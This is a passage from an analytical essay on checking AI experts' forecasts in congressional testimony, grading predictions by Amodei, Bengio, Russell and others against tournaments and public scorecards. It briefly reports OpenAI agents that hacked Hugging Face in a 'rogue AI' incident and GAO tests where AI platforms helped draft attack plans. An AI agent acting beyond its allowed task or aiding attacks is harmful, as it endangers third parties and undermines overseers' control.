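People also think less of an expert whose conclusion they dislike. Anderson describes an experiment in which the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues showed members of the public photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate experts. They varied whether each expert called the risk from global warming high or low. The table gives the percentage of each group who agreed that the person was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

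| Participants' values | Expert says risk is high | Expert says risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian and communitarian | 89% | 51% |
| Hierarchical and individualist | 23% | 86% |

The credentials were the same in both columns, so they could not have caused the differences. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) found that officials held more accurate factual beliefs than the public but were just as divided by party. Legislators know more about policy than the public, but knowing more doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from disagreeing along party lines about the facts.

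The kind of organisation behind a claim also matters. *Associations, Think Tanks Have a Leg Up in Advocacy Game* (Associations Now, 2019) reports on a survey of 173 congressional staffers for the Public Affairs Council. Staffers trusted federal watchdogs most, and they trusted associations and think tanks more than other private-sector advocates. The official setting seems to add little credibility. *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion* (Nyhan, 2010) found in a large number of experiments, many of them national surveys, that describing a statement as congressional or court testimony rarely made it more persuasive.

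Money may also affect staff judgements. About 45% of the senior congressional staff whom Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2022) surveyed said they had changed their opinion of legislation after a group donated to their member. People are more likely to understate such an influence on themselves than to exaggerate it. But a donation often comes with meetings and information, so the answers don't show that the money itself changed their minds.

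Legislators also rely on the judgement of colleagues. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) describes two studies. Adam Zelizer gave state legislators briefings on pending bills. Those who received them became more likely to co-sponsor the bills, and so did the colleagues who shared their offices. Christian Fong found that when legislators joined a new committee mid-term, their usual allies began voting with them more often on that committee's subjects.

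A legislator with hundreds of bills to consider can reasonably follow a better-informed colleague. But an AI expert who persuades one respected member, such as Jay Obernolte, may then gain many votes from people who never heard the argument. Those votes are not separate endorsements of the expert, just as a second expert in Goldman's problem who only repeats the first adds no independent support.

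## Were the predictions in AI testimony ever checked?

Apparently no one has publicly checked the predictions in AI testimony. Three web searches turned up no case in which a committee, its staff, a congressional support agency or a researcher went back to a hearing and worked out which forecasts had come true, and no case in which a member of Congress confronted a returning witness with an old forecast. The searches may have missed examples, because a staff memo on a witness's record would probably stay private and a single question in a long hearing is easy to overlook. Such an audit is possible, since a professional society carried one out on missile-defence testimony in 1971.

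### The nearest things to a check

The closest thing to a check on testimony that the searches found was Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, a website with no named author. Its rules allow predictions from testimony, interviews and social media posts, but the searches found no verdict on the site about a forecast made at a hearing. Other sources check forecasts made outside Congress. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own, and Fortune (2026) checked one by Dario Amodei about AI-written code.

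Hawley's hearing of 30 September 2026, on the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, would have been a natural occasion to revisit testimony from the July 2023 hearing he led with Blumenthal. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) names both senators in its coverage. In 2023 Amodei had told them about AutoGPT, a program that got chatbots to take actions on the internet. He said it did not work very well yet but might be "a taste of the future". The searches found no report that either senator returned to that remark after the hack.

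Legislators who doubted the warnings could also have checked a forecast that month. In July 2023 Amodei had predicted a serious biological risk within two to three years, and the three years had just ended. But when Raw Story asked Republican senators about new warnings from AI insiders for *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Ted Cruz, Rick Scott and Ted Budd all questioned the companies' motives. Cruz saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Scott said businesses had asked him for regulation for the same reason when he was a governor. Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own future security products. Goldman would agree that an interest is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether the earlier warnings were right.

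At a House Oversight hearing in June 2025, Marjorie Taylor Greene asked each of the five witnesses whether they could predict AI's future in one, five or ten years. All of them said no, according to Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarises technology hearings. Yet several made predictions at the same hearing. The security expert Bruce Schneier said AI would probably eliminate many apprentice-level jobs, such as those of junior lawyers, and another witness said unemployment would rise significantly without serious investment in retraining. Adam Thierer was more optimistic. He at least cited the record of past predictions, though selectively, pointing out that fears of job losses, for example among radiologists, had often been unfounded.

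At the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal cited a failed forecast from Stuart Russell's written testimony to argue that people underestimate human ingenuity. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford had said that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". Two of the witnesses mentioned their own forecasting records. Yoshua Bengio admitted that he and many other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and had since revised their estimates. Amodei wrote that he had helped to document the trend of rapid AI improvement in 2018 and had seen it "borne out many times". He may well be right, but he gave only one concrete example, that chatbots had learned to tell good jokes, and he listed no failed predictions.

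Congress has an agency, the GAO, that can produce its own evidence. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests in which common AI platforms helped create viable attack plans. These tests examined AI products and did not check what experts had said in testimony.

### Nine forecasts from two hearings

The table gives verdicts on nine forecasts from the official records of the July 2023 Senate hearing and the September 2025 House hearing. The method is to take the witness's words literally, count any deadline from the day of the hearing, and compare the forecast with the evidence as of early December 2026. "Cannot be resolved" means the words fit any outcome. The witnesses are a company head, two academics who warn about AI's dangers, an economist who expects rapid progress, and a sceptic. Nine forecasts picked for variety can't show which witness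 forecasts best.

| Witness | Forecast | Deadline | Condition | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | "A substantial risk" that AI can supply every missing step in a biological attack | July 2025 to July 2026 | "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place" | Company decisions, an expert survey and a laboratory trial | Fair graders could differ |
| Amodei, 2023 | Risks from "truly autonomous models" will take longer, but maybe not "a whole lot more" | Not long after July 2026 | None | OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | Probably true |
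| Amodei, 2023 | The factors behind AI progress are "not likely to slow down anytime soon" | None | None | METR found faster progress in 2026 | True so far |
| Bengio, 2023 | Human-level AI "could be within a few years or decades" | None | None | "Could" fits any outcome | Cannot be resolved |
| Russell, 2023 | AI will be responsible for "the majority of economic output in the United States" | None | "if things go as expected" | AI is nowhere near this share | Not yet true, and no date to miss |
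| Hammond, 2025 | AI agents will be able to do tasks that take a person eight hours | May to November 2026 | If the trend continues | METR measured up to 27 hours | True at a 50% success rate |
| Hammond, 2025 | "Now plausible" that the first superintelligent AI scientists will appear | End of 2025 | None | "Plausible" fits any outcome | Cannot be resolved |
| Hammond, 2025 | AI systems will build their own successors some time this decade | End of the decade | None | People still direct the work | Too early |
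| Turner Lee, 2025 | That will "take longer" than 2026 | None | None | It has not happened, with less than four weeks of 2026 left | Almost certainly true |

Hammond's eight-hour forecast is the easiest to grade, because an outside organisation measures the result. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would have reached eight hours around May 2026, at the early end of Hammond's range. METR's newer tasks are harder, so models may have passed eight hours on the older ones sooner. Grading the forecast at a higher success rate would require other figures.

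Turner Lee also gets a hit, but an easy one, because she only had to be right about the following 15 months.

How Amodei's forecast about autonomous AI is graded depends on which of his answers the grader uses. In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he first said the risks from autonomous AI might not take a whole lot longer than the biological ones, and later that truly autonomous AI was maybe not much further off. Near the end, he put the risks of AI copying itself at "some unspecified period after that". The first two answers give a rough date, and the Hugging Face attack came exactly three years after the hearing. A stricter grader could object that the agents were not "truly autonomous" because OpenAI had set them to work on a test.

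His forecast that progress wouldn't slow down could have been much more precise. In Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, he multiplied three factors together:

- the number of chips used to train a model, which was growing two- to fivefold a year;
- the speed of the chips, which was doubling every one to two years;
- the efficiency of the training algorithms, which was doubling roughly every year.

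Together, these rates come to growth of about six to 20 times a year, or roughly 180 to 8,000 times over three years. He said only that the factors were unlikely to slow down "anytime soon". Researchers could have checked all three if he had forecast that each rate would hold until July 2026. METR's results support him indirectly, because they measure what AI systems can do rather than what goes into training them.

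### "Could", missing dates and loose retellings

Much testimony contains even less that can be checked. In *Alstott Testimony*, Alstott told the Senate's homeland security committee that AI "could also pose novel threats to national defense and homeland security". This was a reasonable warning, but it would be true even if no such threat ever appeared. A witness could make such a claim checkable by giving a probability or, if prepared to be wrong, by saying "will" instead of "could".

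Russell gave no date for his forecast that AI will produce most of America's output, so it can't be proven wrong. If it hasn't come true by 2060, he can still say that it will. He also qualified it with "if things go as expected", so he could attribute a failure to unexpected events.

Predictions with numbers can be just as hard to check. At the June 2025 hearing, according to Nimitz Tech, experts and legislators cited estimates that AI could eliminate up to 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Although this gives a percentage and a deadline, "up to 50%" includes 2%, and "could" allows for no job losses at all.

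Some influential statements describe the present rather than predict the future. Russell told senators in 2023 that people had slightly overstated the threat from Chinese AI, and that Chinese institutions had mostly built copycat systems that weren't nearly as good as the American ones. Better Chinese models in later years don't prove him wrong, because he was describing 2023, but a senator could easily have relied on his statement as a guide to the next few years.

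Legislators sometimes made plainer predictions than their witnesses did, and two of those predictions have been right so far. Representative Zoe Lofgren said in June 2023 that AI "will create risks to our Nation's cybersecurity in the near term", according to the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A month later, Senator Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause in AI development was going to happen.

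But legislators also changed forecasts when they repeated them. At the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal said that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, but Amodei had given a range of two to three years. Blumenthal later said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away, not decades. Bengio answered that it could take a few years but "could also be a couple of decades". Anyone who relied on the senators' questions to check the predictions would therefore be checking claims that the witnesses had not made.

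### Amodei's forecast on biological attacks

Amodei's biological forecast deserves a full attempt because it has a date, a stated condition and a good deal of later evidence. He gave it in four versions:

- In his written testimony, he extrapolated from the AI systems of 2023 to those expected in two to three years. He saw "a substantial risk" that they would be able to fill in all the missing pieces of a biological attack, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".
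- In his opening statement, he left out the condition and said this would enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. The Washington Times (2023) also reported the forecast without the condition.
- In answer to Blumenthal, he called the biological risks "likely to come in 2 to 3 years".
- Near the end, he named "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024", and said that without restraints on AI systems "we're going to have a really bad time".

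"Substantial" and "likely" are different forecasts. Many people would call a 20% chance of a catastrophe substantial, but hardly anyone would call it likely. The difference matters when grading a forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 70% scores 0.49. Amodei gave no number, so a grader has to choose one for him.

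The missing pieces were steps that, in Amodei's account, required expertise that people couldn't get from Google or textbooks.

According to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior safety staff at Anthropic warned Amodei in February 2025, about 19 months after the hearing, that without the right safeguards people could use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help create bioweapons. The model was days from release. In May 2025 Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Opus 4, with stricter protections. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that the model had crossed its danger threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out. The threshold concerned significant help for people with basic technical training who wanted to make such weapons. By *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic was treating its model as having reached the lower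 of two thresholds, which covers known types of chemical and biological weapons. The higher one covers novel types.

The timing fits the forecast well, since Opus 4 came out two months before the two-year mark. But a careful company should add safeguards before it is sure it needs them, so adding them is weak evidence that the danger had arrived. Anthropic also made both the forecast and the decision, and it benefits from looking powerful and careful. The Opus 5.5 document came out about two months after the three-year mark.

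In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked experts in biology and biosecurity about accidental and deliberate epidemics caused by people. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The institute reported that one model had already done so in April 2025.

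A fivefold increase in the risk of a catastrophe supports the word "substantial", and the test result supports Amodei's dates. However, 1.5% a year is far below "likely", and the risk figures are opinions about an event that hasn't happened. A model can also do well on a written test without being able to guide a beginner through the practical work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of virology-related tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

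This is the best evidence against the forecast, but it has limits. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. For a typical single task, the estimated effect of AI ranged from making success about a quarter less likely to making it 2.6 times as likely. The trial used models from mid-2025, the start of Amodei's period, and models improved a lot in the following year. The participants were also novices, and AI might be more useful to someone who has laboratory skills but lacks one piece of knowledge.

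The grade depends on what the grader takes the forecast to mean:

| Reading of the forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Someone carries out a large AI-assisted biological attack by July 2026 | False, but Amodei did not forecast this |
| AI can get a novice through all the practical work by July 2026 | Probably false for mid-2025 models, unknown for mid-2026 models |
| A leading developer can no longer rule out that AI gives serious help | True by May 2025 |
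| AI can supply every missing step if nobody adds safeguards | Cannot be resolved from products that have safeguards |

The last row comes closest to the written testimony, but fair graders could still grade it in three different ways. One would say that companies did add guardrails, so the condition was never met and the forecast is void. Another would say that the right test is to switch the filters off, because a filter stops a model from answering but doesn't remove the information from it. The third would look at models that anyone can download. Amodei told the senators that a company that releases a model this way can't monitor how people use it or cut anyone off. The guardrails were therefore in place for some models and much weaker for others.

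It seems fairest to grade the written version of Amodei's prediction "cannot be resolved". He deserves some credit for the timing, because within two years at least one leading developer had to make real decisions about this danger. But the prediction can't be graded fully correct while the laboratory evidence shows no clear benefit to novices. The spoken version, which called the risks "likely", deserves a lower grade. In January 2026 he made a comparison that is even harder to grade, writing that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", as quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026).

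Better evidence would have required someone other than the developers to run the tests. The biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby proposed something similar in written testimony to a Senate health subcommittee. He wanted companies to test models that could be seriously misused, and a government agency to audit the models and tell Congress what further powers it needed. Regular audits could also have shown whether Amodei's forecast was coming true.

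### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Amodei made his forecast partly to stop it from coming true, so no one can tell from the absence of an attack whether safeguards worked or the danger was never real.

Even if there were no safeguards, a few years without a rare disaster would be weak evidence about its probability. At the institute's higher estimate of 1.5% a year, the chance of three years without such an epidemic is about 96%. At the lower estimate of 0.3%, it is about 99%. In Goldman's terms, the ratio between the two is close to 1, so three years without an epidemic should barely change anyone's mind about which estimate is right.

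A bad forecaster can therefore claim that their warning prevented any disaster that didn't happen. The claim is more believable if there is separate evidence that the danger existed, such as tests on a model with its safeguards removed. It also matters whether the warning came before the precaution. Anthropic had begun to add its protections before Amodei testified, so the hearing can't have prompted them.

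A witness can avoid much of the problem by giving two probabilities, one with the recommended policy and one without it. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its survey. Its median expert thought the 1.5% risk would fall to 0.4% if governments required checks on orders for synthetic DNA and companies protected their proprietary models. Bengio told the senators that the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100", but he didn't say what the probability was to begin with. A drop from 50% to 0.5% would matter far more to a legislator than one from 0.1% to 0.001%.

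Reassuring forecasts can undermine themselves too. If a sceptic persuades Congress that AI can't help anyone make a weapon, and companies then drop their safeguards, the forecast may fail because people believed it. A sceptic may also appear to have been right only because other people took precautions.

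## How accurate have AI experts been where someone kept score?

Several groups outside Congress have asked AI experts for forecasts with dates and numbers, and later checked their accuracy. Panels of experts and skilled forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. But scorecards of famous people's predictions usually show that most gave too early a date or were wrong altogether. Both findings can be true because people who attract attention for a prediction have usually predicted something dramatic.

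### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It recruited 89 superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds.

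By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. On four of them, all about tests of AI, the systems did better than either group expected. The table gives the average probability each group had put on the result, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
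|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of these results more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did, but still put each one below 50%. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence than a single miss, which would mean little. The questions overlap, though, because whatever makes a model better at competition mathematics probably helps it at the Olympiad too.

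The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate only in the field where progress was fast.

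Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

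Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend line.

The Forecasting Research Institute also examined whether accuracy on short-term questions could show whose views on human extinction to trust. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The participants may have been too similar in accuracy for 38 questions to reveal a modest link. Still, nobody has shown that people who are better at predicting AI test scores are also better at predicting catastrophes.

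More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the same institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveys every month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and the institute puts the same questions to members of the public. The first results suggest that the panelists still underestimated AI progress, even though they had seen it outpace the forecasts of 2022.

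Many of the panel's questions run to 2030 or 2040, so a full score is years away. But AI has already passed some of the levels that panellists expected later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several of the forecasts with what happened:

- Most panellists thought that by the end of 2026 AI agents would be able to do three-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Agents reached that level in April.
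- Most expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It was already $100 billion in July.

Benjamin Todd is a panellist and chose which forecasts to discuss, so this is not a score for the whole panel. He includes his own failures, such as his prediction that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panellists forecast lower scores, but AI scored 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

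Almost everyone underestimated progress in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd. If the solution holds up, the 60% forecast will look reasonable, but the solution came about one year into the 15 years that the forecast covered.

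Other AI researchers were much further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, in which the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who expected rapid progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

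Panellists have since raised their expectations of AI. In the first survey and again in April and May 2026, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more in 2022, raised their average about twice as much as the experts did.

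### One-year forecasts

At the end of 2024, a group called Sage used its AI Digest website to survey 421 people about what AI would do in 2025. They came mostly through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, and most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so as a group they expected much faster progress than most researchers did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

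| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
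| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except for one clear miss on hacking. Some respondents had an advantage because, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

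The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a baseline from August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI estimates that the December baseline was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimate was 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The low estimate for weapons suggests that even people who worried about AI underestimated the danger Amodei had described to the Senate. But OpenAI decides its own ratings, so respondents had to predict the company's decisions as well as the technology. A fourth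 question, on persuasion, became void when OpenAI dropped the category.

### Public scorecards

Everyone who takes a survey answers the same questions. Most public scorecards instead collect predictions that people chose to make, and the results depend heavily on who selects and grades those predictions.

The State of AI Report ends each edition with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, posts a yearly list of other people's predictions with her verdicts on the forum LessWrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what it calls the loudest predictions about AI.

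Other graders have checked the predictions in two long texts. *Situational Awareness* is a 165-page essay from June 2024 in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted human-level AI by 2027 and a race with China. *AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified at Hawley's hearing in September 2026, and four co-authors. They graded their own predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and an outsider has tried to grade them in *AI 2027 Tracker*.

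| Scorecard | Who chose the forecasts | Who graded them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, 2018–2025 | Its authors, in advance | Its authors | 33 hits, 13 partial hits, 23 misses |
| jessicata, forecasts for 2025 | The compiler | The compiler | 1 correct, 1 partly correct, 9 false or mostly false |
| AI Forecast Ledger, September 2026 | The website, for prominence | The website | 1 hit, 4 misses, 6 open |
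| *Situational Awareness*, mid-2026 | A reader | The same reader, with help from Anthropic's Claude | 3 on track, 1 wrong, 4 open or too early to grade |
| *AI 2027*, February 2026 | Its authors, in advance | Its authors | Progress at about 65% of the predicted pace |
| *AI 2027 Tracker*, April 2026 | An outsider, from the scenario | The same outsider | 27 of 53 confirmed, ahead or on track |

The State of AI Report's predictions were right 48% of the time counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial ones. That record is hard to judge because the report gives no probabilities and mostly predicts specific, unlikely events, such as the collapse of a named merger. Someone who predicted every year that nothing unusual would happen might score higher, but those predictions wouldn't be useful. In a July 2026 analysis that gave half credit for partial hits, the report's predictions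 about what AI companies would do scored 75%, compared with 38% each for geopolitics and investment, but those last two figures are based on only four predictions each.

Many of the State of AI Report's missed predictions came true later. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which was right about the direction but wrong about the date. The report deserves credit for publishing every miss. However, its list of best forecasts, *The Calls We Got Right*, includes one about opposition to data centres that it had graded as only partly right.

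Eight of the nine failed predictions on Jessica Taylor's list overestimated AI, and the ninth, her own, underestimated it. Elon Musk was wrong that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Miles Brundage, now on the EU's scientific panel, predicted that AI capable of causing a very serious incident would arrive that year, and he was probably wrong too. The only clear success was Gary Marcus's prediction that no AI system would complete more than four tasks on an agreed list by the end of the year. Taylor warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive, so her list can't show what experts in general believed.

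She also graded as false Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Some of her readers disagreed about what he had meant. He may have meant lines of code, though a simple program can produce millions of useless ones, or code that companies use, which would require deciding which companies to count.

A strict deadline can also make the better forecaster look worse. One entry gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. The prediction failed, but AI seems to have solved one about nine months after the deadline. Anyone who shared the median researcher's view that this would take until 2054 would have scored better on the 2025 question, despite apparently being off by nearly three decades.

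The clearest criticism of *Situational Awareness* concerns its prediction that openly available models would fade and leave the United States with a lasting lead. By mid-2026, Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind the best private ones, though defenders reply that the very best models did stay private. The essay also suggested that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. Graders called this a miss in the spring, when the highest estimate was about $60 billion. By July, on the figures Todd uses, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, so the forecast was close to correct if it was about the industry but still wrong if it was about one company.

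*AI 2027* has had the most thorough grading, and the results depended on the method. Its authors estimated how fast each measure was moving compared with the scenario. Averaging over categories, the method they preferred, gave 58–66% of the predicted pace, while averaging over the 15 individual predictions gave 75%. The second figure is higher because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

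*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) put the pace at 70–90%. By then the forecasters had removed their benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one clear miss, so some of the improvement may come from the change in what they counted. Their largest error was on how much the public would care about AI. The scenario also described China merging its AI companies into one national project, which had not happened.

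Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up AI research enough to put the world five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. They relied on a rough estimate by METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as usual, mostly because of AI. Their own model had given this less than a 4% chance in August. The scenario, which many people had dismissed as wildly aggressive, was too fast on most measures in its first year but may have been too slow on this important measure in its second.

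Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 before publication, though Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely single year.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

People often say that experts underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how quickly it will affect the economy. The first claim fits the 2022 tournament and the expert panel. It fits the 2025 survey less well, because respondents were about right on most tests and overestimated how well AI would fix software.

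The accuracy of economic forecasts about AI depends on which effect was being forecast. Forecasters have repeatedly set revenue too low. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Forecasts about jobs have more often been too dramatic. The AI Forecast Ledger lists as misses Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Todd notes that most forecasters on the expert panel expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and so far they are right. Companies can spend a great deal on AI well before it changes national statistics.

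Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, one should expect it in six to 18. That standard is generous, since it allows up to three times as long as they predicted. Hinton's radiology forecast would still fail it, because it was wrong even five years after its deadline.

It is risky for legislators to correct for bias by assuming that AI will always arrive sooner than experts expect, because the same expert can err in different directions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the speakers at Sanders's briefing, reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark and much too low on revenue. Her forecasts for 2026 were too cautious about capabilities. In the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged in August that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster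 than she had predicted in January. Several AI systems had already got perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, which she had thought about 80% likely to be possible by the end of the year. She had thought it unlikely that AI would be able to plan a 100-guest wedding, and no system was close to doing so.

*AI 2027* also reversed direction, pushing its dates back during 2025 and bringing them forward again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months of new evidence.

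Todd gives two reasons for his errors that may apply to other forecasters. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On many tests it takes about as much progress to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so scores can stay tiny for a long time and then rise suddenly.

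### Skill or luck?

Cotra came third out of 421 in the 2025 survey. That is impressive, but luck could explain it, because the survey had only ten questions that could be scored. If 421 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, four or five would probably get at least nine right. Peter Wildeford's 14th place may be better evidence of skill, because he has often finished near the top of other contests.

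A forecaster's general outlook on AI seems to be a poor guide to their accuracy. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to outdo human workers by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. A legislator who trusted only the enthusiasts or only the sceptics would have gained little accuracy on those questions.

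Individual experts disagree a lot, so some could be reliably more accurate than others. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to use resolved questions to find the most accurate panellists and see what they believe about other subjects, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. All panellists get the same questions in each monthly survey, so this could become the best test of individual skill in the field.

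The scorecards contain no comparable evidence for the best-known experts. Marcus was right about the list of tasks but wrong to dismiss Schmidt's claim about mathematics. Amodei's forecast about code was too early. Marcus and Amodei each have only a few graded forecasts, chosen by other people, and a different selection could easily reverse the comparison.

Kokotajlo has a much longer public record, which includes his misses. But most of the 53 predictions on the tracker depend on one assumption, that AI would improve very quickly. Many of them will therefore be right or wrong together, so they don't count as 53 separate tests of his judgement.

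## What can a forecasting score tell a legislator?

A forecasting score condenses a list of forecasts into one number. If two experts have answered the same questions, and enough of them, a legislator can use their scores to see which expert gave better probabilities. Testimony seldom meets either condition. A legislator can learn much less from one expert's score alone, and mathematicians have proved that someone who knows nothing about a subject can pass some of the obvious tests of expertise.

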